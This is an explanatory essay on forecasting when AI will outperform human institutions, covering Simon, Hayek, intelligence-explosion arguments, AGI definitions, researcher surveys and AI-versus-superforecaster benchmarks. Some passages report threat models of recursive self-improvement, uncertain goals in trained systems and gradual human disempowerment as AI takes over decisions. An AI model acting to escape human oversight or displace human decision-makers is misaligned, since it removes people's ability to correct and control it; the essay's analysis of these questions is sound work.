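# Will AI reasoning outrun the limits of human institutions and culture, and on what timescale?

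## Human limits in making decisions, and why people ask whether AI will pass them

People can take in and work out only so much when they settle economic and social questions, such as what a factory should make or where a city should build housing. They decide these questions together through institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles such as firms, markets, courts, agencies and legislatures. They also draw on culture, the knowledge, skills, norms and values that people learn from one another and pass on. Whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) will get past the limits of these arrangements is a forecasting question, and the answer depends on what counts as a limit.

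"Limit" has two meanings here. It can mean the quality of decisions that people and their institutions now reach, which AI would have to beat. It can also mean the slowness of organizations, laws and habits, which holds back what AI changes even where AI is already good enough. AI may pass these two limits many years apart.

### What one person can work out

In mid-twentieth-century economics textbooks, a rational person considers every available action and chooses the one with the largest sum of P(*s*) × V(*s*) over its possible outcomes *s*, where P(*s*) is the probability of an outcome and V(*s*) is its value. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Herbert Simon, 1955) pointed out that this requires a definite value for every outcome, a consistent ranking of them all, and a probability for each. Simon saw no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity. The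 alternative, later called bounded rationality, is that people have limited information, time and computing power, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Attention and memory narrow the choice before any calculation starts, since people weigh only the options that come to mind.

Simon's everyday example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The best policy is to refuse any offer below the average price that waiting would bring, which the seller can find by working backwards from the last possible day. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. The seller should therefore hold out for at least $15,000 on the second day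 and $16,250 on the first. This calculation is easy only because the seller knows the odds. A real seller does not know them and so, Simon wrote, starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts the price, without calculating any probabilities.

Shortcuts of this kind save a lot of work. Simon tried one on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves (eight by each player) allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He looked for a clearly won position rather than the best possible move, which reduced the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100. However, the search stops at the first acceptable option, so a better one may go unnoticed.

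### What many people know, and how long they take to decide

Decisions that affect many people are hard even for a clever person, because the relevant facts are spread across many people. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called this the real economic problem of society. He accepted that experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. A central planner cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians add things up by ignoring the small differences between them, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to decide.

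That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices supply this information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economize on tin or switch to substitutes. They can do this knowing only the price, and hardly any of them know why it rose.

Many social decisions have no price to bring together what different people know, so people must meet, talk, vote and hear appeals. When a family wants to add a storey to its house, a neighbour may know that the street floods and a firefighter may know which lanes an engine can enter, but the planning officer knows neither until somebody speaks up. The law therefore requires a notice period, then perhaps a hearing and a committee vote, and an objector may appeal. Most of the time goes on waiting and very little on thinking, but the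 wait gives people with local knowledge a chance to come forward and a court a chance to correct a mistake.

Members of a group may also prefer different options, since, as Simon noted, the group's choice has a separate payoff for each of them. In such cases there may be no single best option, even for a faster or cleverer decision-maker.

### What people inherit

English speakers still write "knight" with a *k* and a *gh*, though most stopped pronouncing those letters centuries ago. Nobody designed the spelling. If one writer drops the silent letters, that writer looks careless, and changing the spelling for everyone would require hundreds of millions of people to relearn a habit at roughly the same time. But the shared spelling also lets a reader in Glasgow understand a letter from Lagos, even if their accents differ.

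Hayek thought most of culture worked this way. People constantly use symbols and rules they do not understand, and by doing so draw on knowledge they do not individually possess. Language is one example, and another is the price system, which people stumbled upon and then learned to use. Some later researchers go further and describe culture as a collective brain. Culture is also hard to improve on purpose, because when nobody fully knows why a custom works, people can't be sure what changing it will break.

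### Where the question came from

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early reason to want help from machines. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, an article that grew out of testimony to a US House of Representatives subcommittee in October 1970, Forrester (1971) wrote that the human mind "is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave". Social systems are full of feedback, meaning that the effects of an action change the conditions that prompted it. Forrester held that people usually describe the parts of such a system correctly but misjudge how the parts will behave together. Debate makes this worse, because each participant reasons from a different mental picture and leaves the assumptions unstated.

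Forrester's best-known case was the declining inner city. Cheap housing draws in people with low incomes until there are more of them than jobs. Incomes fall, landlords abandon buildings, and the buildings still occupy land that employers could have used. Forrester tested four common remedies in a computer model of this process (creating jobs, training workers, federal aid and low-cost housing), and their effects ranged from neutral to harmful. The result depends on assumptions built into the model, chiefly that people keep moving until no area is more attractive than another, and Forrester granted that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. *Magical systems thinking*, a later critique in the magazine Works in Progress, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the failures of complex systems, which is that successes come from starting small.

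Forrester and Hayek disagree about what most limits human decisions, which matters for any forecast about AI. In Forrester's view, the main difficulty is that people cannot see the consequences of information they already have. If so, a machine that reasons better could soon improve on their decisions. If Hayek is right, better reasoning in one place would help little, because the facts never reach that place. AI would have to be present wherever the facts are, in every warehouse and sales office, before it could do better than a market.

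People also ask the question because machines might come to improve themselves. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea to government in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that intelligent machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and would need to, since their own efficiency would put people out of work. He also thought machines could ease Hayek's problem by sharing information so closely that they acted as one, while the members of a human committee have only speech, which is slow. Good thought people would take the machines' advice if it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

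Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) set out the argument that still underlies the fastest forecasts. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The argument gives a reason to expect such a loop but doesn't establish how fast it would run, since each round may need experiments, chips or electricity that intelligence alone does not supply. Good also compared the machine with a single brilliant person, which is a lower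 bar than a firm or a market.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the argument widely known, compared speeds of adaptation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same trials at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. Good, like Simon, had also put dates on machine intelligence. He guessed 1978 in his earlier essay, and in the later one he thought it more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine.

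### Language models and AI agents

The AI systems in question are mostly language models and the agents that developers build on them. A language model is a very large neural network, a web of adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next word in a text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that because models are trained this way, nobody can be sure what goals the finished system pursues. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* uses that report's definition of an AI agent as a system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. For example, a person might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and leave the plan and the transactions to it.

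As of December 2026, AI agents do expert work in fields where someone can check the answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The evaluation organization METR tracks a more general measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*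 (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is that training by trial and reward works best when each attempt gets a quick, clear verdict. A program passes or fails its tests, but it may take years to see whether a merger or a housing law was wise, and people may still disagree then. A long time horizon in software is therefore only indirect evidence about such decisions. Simon expected this kind of unevenness in 1955, writing that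 where either the computer or the human scored as a genius, "the other would appear a moron".

### A standard and a brake

To pass human limits, AI would have to outperform institutions as well as individuals. None of Hayek's tin users could have worked out how the whole world should share a smaller supply of tin, but together they come close to doing it. Institutions and culture constrain people, but they also let people do far more than one mind could. An AI could therefore reason better than any single economist without outperforming the price system, or know more law than any judge without outperforming a court with its witnesses and appeals. Genewein and colleagues accordingly compare superintelligence with large organizations of people. This standard also changes as people in firms and agencies use AI themselves, and it could even fall. Hadfield and Koh warn that if AI shopping agents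 share the same biases, prices may stop reflecting what buyers want.

Some writers expect AI to change society slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) treats Vinge's Singularity as science fiction that has lasted too long, and denies that even AI as capable as a person would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) argues that government officials whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. If so, change in government is slow partly because of officials' motives, and more capable models will not remove that obstacle.

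But competition encourages automation. Vinge thought its economic and military advantages were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this point to decision-makers at every level, arguing that those who keep people involved lose ground to those who do not. It adds that economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without human participation, and that this protection weakens as AI takes over the work. Institutional delays also affect some groups more than others. A slow legislature does little to slow a software company, and it delays the laws that might restrain one, which is the worry behind *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026).

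AI might meet the standard for some decision, such as which building permits to grant, years before the law allows anyone to rely on it. Conversely, a firm under pressure to cut costs may let an AI system decide without a person approving each case, even though the system still decides worse than the managers it replaces.

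## Deciding exactly what is being forecast

In 2026 two groups of forecasters published dates for advanced AI that were more than twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

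However, the two groups were forecasting different events. Lifland and colleagues mean roughly when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. That could happen inside one company, with a system nobody else can use. The panel forecast when a system on the market would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited price. The first event could happen in 2027 and the second in 2050.

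### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three stages that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people widely use the capability in products or everyday work. Transformation begins when productivity, jobs, security or relations between countries measurably change. For example, the capability to decide applications for house extensions exists once a system in a laboratory decides them as well as a planning office does. Deployment comes when many towns use the system, and transformation when builders finish noticeably more homes or rents fall.

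AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The lag between a new capability and its wider use or effects varies a great deal. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

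Which stage matters depends on why someone wants the forecast. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know when the capability will arrive, since a single attacker with such a system can do damage before the technology is widely used. A ministry that plans retraining can wait for evidence from the labor market.

Deployment includes both advice and delegation, but only delegation changes who decides, so separating them helps in forecasting who decides. A planning officer may ask an AI system for advice on every application and still sign each decision. Under delegation, the system decides and no person approves each case.

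Society could also change before AGI arrives, because each capability goes through the stages separately. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave, on average, a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, but their median date for AGI was 2050.

### Which humans AI has to beat

Forecasters also differ in whom they compare AI with. The lowest standard in common use is a typical person. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and the term has that meaning below unless a source defines it differently. One test of this kind, described by Sarma and colleagues, scores AI against a well-educated adult on ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness.

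But a typical person cannot audit a bank or draft a merger contract. A stricter standard compares machines with the typical person who does the job for a living. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used this standard. To meet it, machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

The Forecasting Research Institute set its bar for AGI higher still. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote on the same page instead describes the event as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a different test because a system could outperform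 a 90th-percentile lawyer and still do worse than the best one.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI at the level of an organized group rather than an individual, but people use the term loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) applies it both to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds and to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold between those two, at AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at nearly everything people do.

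They also set a minimum: an ASI must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. That is about as many people as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, and they may use only the technology, textbooks and other cultural knowledge available in 2010. The ASI must also take less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 working years, and at a factor of ten the ASI would have to beat its result in about one year.

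Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise rise along with AI. In the extreme case, a group of people could solve any problem by building an ASI and giving it the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than people. Ten years would not be enough to build an ASI starting from 2010 technology. They also considered calling an AI superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to the results. They rejected this definition partly because it may set a much higher bar, since people might keep improving an AI's results long after the AI alone can outperform people working without it.

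Comparing AI with the people and tools of a fixed year makes forecasts easier to compare, but it can mislead someone choosing whether to delegate a decision to AI. A planning office in 2030 will have the software of 2030. If its officers and their AI tools together decide better than the AI alone, the office has a reason to keep the officers, even if the AI easily beats the officers of 2010. Real governments also coordinate much less well than the experts imagined in the definition of superintelligence, so AI might outperform an actual agency at some task long before it meets that definition.

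### One survey, two dates

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so both forecasts were about capability.

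Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. In a similar 2022 survey, the years were 2060 and 2164. The gap between tasks and occupations already existed in 2016, when researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

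These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do almost any occupation, so the second date should be close to the first. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is 69 years later. They assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed much in their opinions. But only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or imagined actual adoption despite being told not to.

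Even specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that the full-automation date requires economic deployment, but the question told respondents to ignore deployment. They also use an older and much lower standard for high-level machine intelligence, the ability to do most human jobs about as well as a typical person.

The format of a question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, in the raw answers, the median was 20 years when respondents were asked how long until the event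 was 50% likely, but only 30% when they were asked how likely it was within 20 years. Grace and colleagues give both formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

Adamczewski also found that people report the task date far more often than the occupation date, and suggested combining the two. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them makes sense if both questions describe the same event, but it mixes two different forecasts if they don't. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that it was an improvement. Respondents still disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%.

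Some of the 2023 answers are out of date. The respondents expected machines to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By 2026 AI had produced the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues list, along with a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. About 15% of invited researchers took part, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* the survey's organizers recommend treating the forecasts as rough estimates. They ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when they wrote the *FAQ*.

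### What a newer survey adds

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, from April and May 2026, is more recent and its question is more precise. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The date of 2050 assumes that this happens, a condition that is easy to miss. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

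Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is roughly 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s. This is approximate because multiplying medians from separate answers does not give an exact median. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, also gave 80%, and their median year under the assumption was 2047. Both groups were predicting how a panel would vote, so their answers also depend on how strictly they expected the panelists to apply the definition.

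Precise definitions will not remove all disagreement. Lifland and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with AGI not reaching the market until 2050. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey. Over half the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and less about how that would affect employment. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they also have a stake in its success.

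### Turning a claim into a question

A forecast is most useful when people who disagree now will later have to agree on who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also made a forecast of this kind, predicting the time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of 2026 at a success rate of 80% rather than the usual 50%. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so the panel could already rule out a slow forecast.

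The claim "AI will outthink governments by 2030" is much harder to check. A forecaster has to make six choices to turn it into a question that someone can settle. House extensions are a convenient example because planning offices decide many similar cases.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to grant or refuse an application to extend a house |
| Human comparison | The council's planning office in 2030, with the software it then uses |
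| Degree of delegation | The system decides without an officer approving each case, and applicants can appeal to a person |
| Place | At least ten councils in England |
| Date | 31 December 2030 |
| Evidence | A blind review of decisions, and the councils' published rules on who decides |

The original claim combines two things, the quality of the decisions and the power to make them. Either can come first, so they need separate questions:

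> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system have made better decisions than the planning offices of at least ten English councils, in a blind review of 1,000 house-extension applications from each council?

> By 31 December 2030, will at least ten English councils let an AI system decide house-extension applications without an officer approving each case?

The first question still needs a rule for "better". The system and the planning office could decide the same applications from the same files, including the neighbours' objections. Wherever they disagreed, independent planning inspectors would choose the better decision without knowing who made it. If there were 100 disagreements, the rule might count the system as better if the inspectors preferred its decision in at least 60. If they chose by coin toss, the system would score that high only about 3% of the time. The forecaster should also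 say in advance that the question is void if nobody runs the review, because otherwise a "no" might only mean that nobody paid for it.

The drawback of narrow questions is that their answers may not apply to broader ones. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms have to replace "AGI" with something they can check, which is usually easier to achieve, and that this probably makes the platforms' dates too early for broader definitions. Deciding on house extensions is likewise easier than most of what governments do. A "yes" to both questions would be little evidence that AI could set a national budget, where there are few comparable cases and people disagree about what the budget is for. A forecast about governments in general therefore needs several such questions, including some about decisions as hard as the budget.

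## Testing AI judgment against the best human forecasters and managers

Judgment can be tested by asking for predictions and comparing them with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this in the 1980s, after noticing that respected experts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from many experts and waited to see which came true. The specialists did barely better than chance, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock later found a small group who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

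The same method suits AI. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) points out that a model cannot have memorized the answer to a question about next month, whereas the answers to many other tests appear in training data. Forecasting is also part of most economic and social decisions. A council that refuses a house extension because the street floods is predicting more floods, and a firm that opens a factory is predicting sales. But a good forecaster may still make poor decisions, because a forecast does not settle which outcome people should want.

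### Scoring a forecast by hand

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates in June? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
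| Will the rail strike go ahead? | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will the mayor win re-election? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The forecaster's Brier score is the average, 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true probability *p*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero when the forecaster reports *p*. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% has 0.30. The second term does not depend on the forecast, so it remains even for someone who knows the true probability, and it limits how much better any AI can score than a good human forecaster.

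Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has mostly reported a rescaled version of the Brier score called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. The forecaster above gets 59.6%. Answering 50% to every question gets 50%, and perfect foresight gets 100%. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but it does not reward honest forecasts in the same way, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew an early claim that it did.

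### ForecastBench

The Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Software generates half of them from published data series. One of these "dataset questions" asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a 30-day period. The other half, the "market questions", come from platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

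Superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so they and the newest models have no questions in common. A raw comparison would therefore favor whoever had the easier questions. For market questions, the Institute corrects for this by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gave 40% to something that then happened, its error was 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% had an error of 0.25, which is 0.11 better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. AI models that answered overlapping sets of questions link the 2024 results to the present ones.

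On these adjusted scores, Bastani and colleagues put superforecasters at 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, again projected November 2026. By March 2026 the same method gave March 2027, or May 2027 on the new index. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line and assumes that progress stays linear.

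Parity, meaning equal accuracy, probably arrived before any of those central dates. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result at least as favorable to the superforecasters about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results cannot prove parity, because a small real gap could also produce them. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

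Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. In October 2026 Harford gave the index scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. All four scores are closer to 50, the score for tossing a coin, than to 100.

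The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, whose scores would replace the two-year-old human ones. It was still collecting human forecasts when Harford wrote, and it does not appear to have published results by early December.

### How much the comparison shows

Most of the published criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters to governments and businesses. It would lose clients if they came to believe that software could forecast just as well. Still, the Institute accepts one of the main points in the company's *Not So Fast*, that comparisons with a 2024 baseline become less reliable every month.

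The Institute's way of collecting human forecasts may also have made superforecasters look worse than they are. They faced many questions in little time and did not work in teams, although earlier trials found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports an average of about eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 on even a basic commercial job, where they can also revise their forecasts as news comes in. Nobody has measured how much these differences affect scores on ForecastBench.

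Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes two other doubts raised by superforecasters the Institute surveyed. The first is that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The second is that many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where a machine gains from looking up every past case. Market questions do not entirely avoid this problem, since one asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is largely a matter of statistics.

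The most serious difficulty is that forecasters see the market price before answering a market question. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of the 122 matched the price exactly. Staying this close to the price scores well because prices are usually accurate, but it requires almost no judgment. Cassi's system also uses prices, but more selectively. When its forecast differs a lot from the price, a model reconsiders the answer, and in January this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

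In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price as its forecast would have scored 70.93 on the market part of the index in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without seeing prices and 68.1 with them, so they would have scored higher by copying the price. Of 527 forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few of 527 forecasters will look good by chance.

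Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, at 5.67 and 4.67 points above the copying score respectively. The human forecasters had also seen the market price, so copying by AI does not explain why the two scored about the same. But because forecasters see the price, the market half of ForecastBench tests whether they can improve on it, which is a narrower skill than forming a view from nothing. The room for improvement is often small, because half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

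A test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions gave a similar result. Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI only matched the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence, since a forecast of 100% scores best whenever the likely outcome happens.

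Some evidence suggests that AI can add information that market prices lack. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater that was less accurate than heavily traded prediction markets. Combining its forecast with the market price was still more accurate than using the price alone, which would not have happened if the system had only repeated the market.

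### Claims of trading profits

If AI forecasters can beat markets, their owners should be getting rich, and some say they are. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met the founder of one forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Alexander believed them but acknowledged that luck could explain the second result.

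These claims deserve less weight than the tournament results. They come from people selling forecasts, and traders who lose money rarely talk about it at conferences. The first gain was about 57,000-fold, which would be hard to get by luck from many small independent bets but easier from a few large, risky ones. A record of every trade would show which kind of betting produced it. Even a genuine record on Kalshi might not carry over to larger sums, because most prediction-market questions attract little money and a big bet moves the price against the bettor.

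### FutureEval, where people and AI answer the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old human baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same new questions in its FutureEval tournaments. In spring 2026, ten professionals with strong records answered 99 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries, petrol prices and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

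Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions. This largely addresses the complaint that some system will always win by luck, because a bot that was lucky on the first set would probably lose its advantage on the second. Each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts.

For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bot team's score is 100 × ln(*b* / *h*), where *b* is the bots' probability and *h* is the professionals'. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots would score about −9.5. Zero means the teams did equally well. The last column converts each average score into a typical ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened.

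| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In Q2 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points, and Metaculus put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.00001.

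Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in this tournament as evidence that people were still better. Those leads have disappeared, even though the professionals had more time and could discuss each question.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. Averaging many forecasts works well when the forecasters are competent and make different mistakes. Here the median counted weak and strong bots equally, and many bots run on the same few models, so they probably share mistakes. A government that asked hundreds of AI systems for advice would have the same problem, and would need a record of their past results to know which ones to trust.

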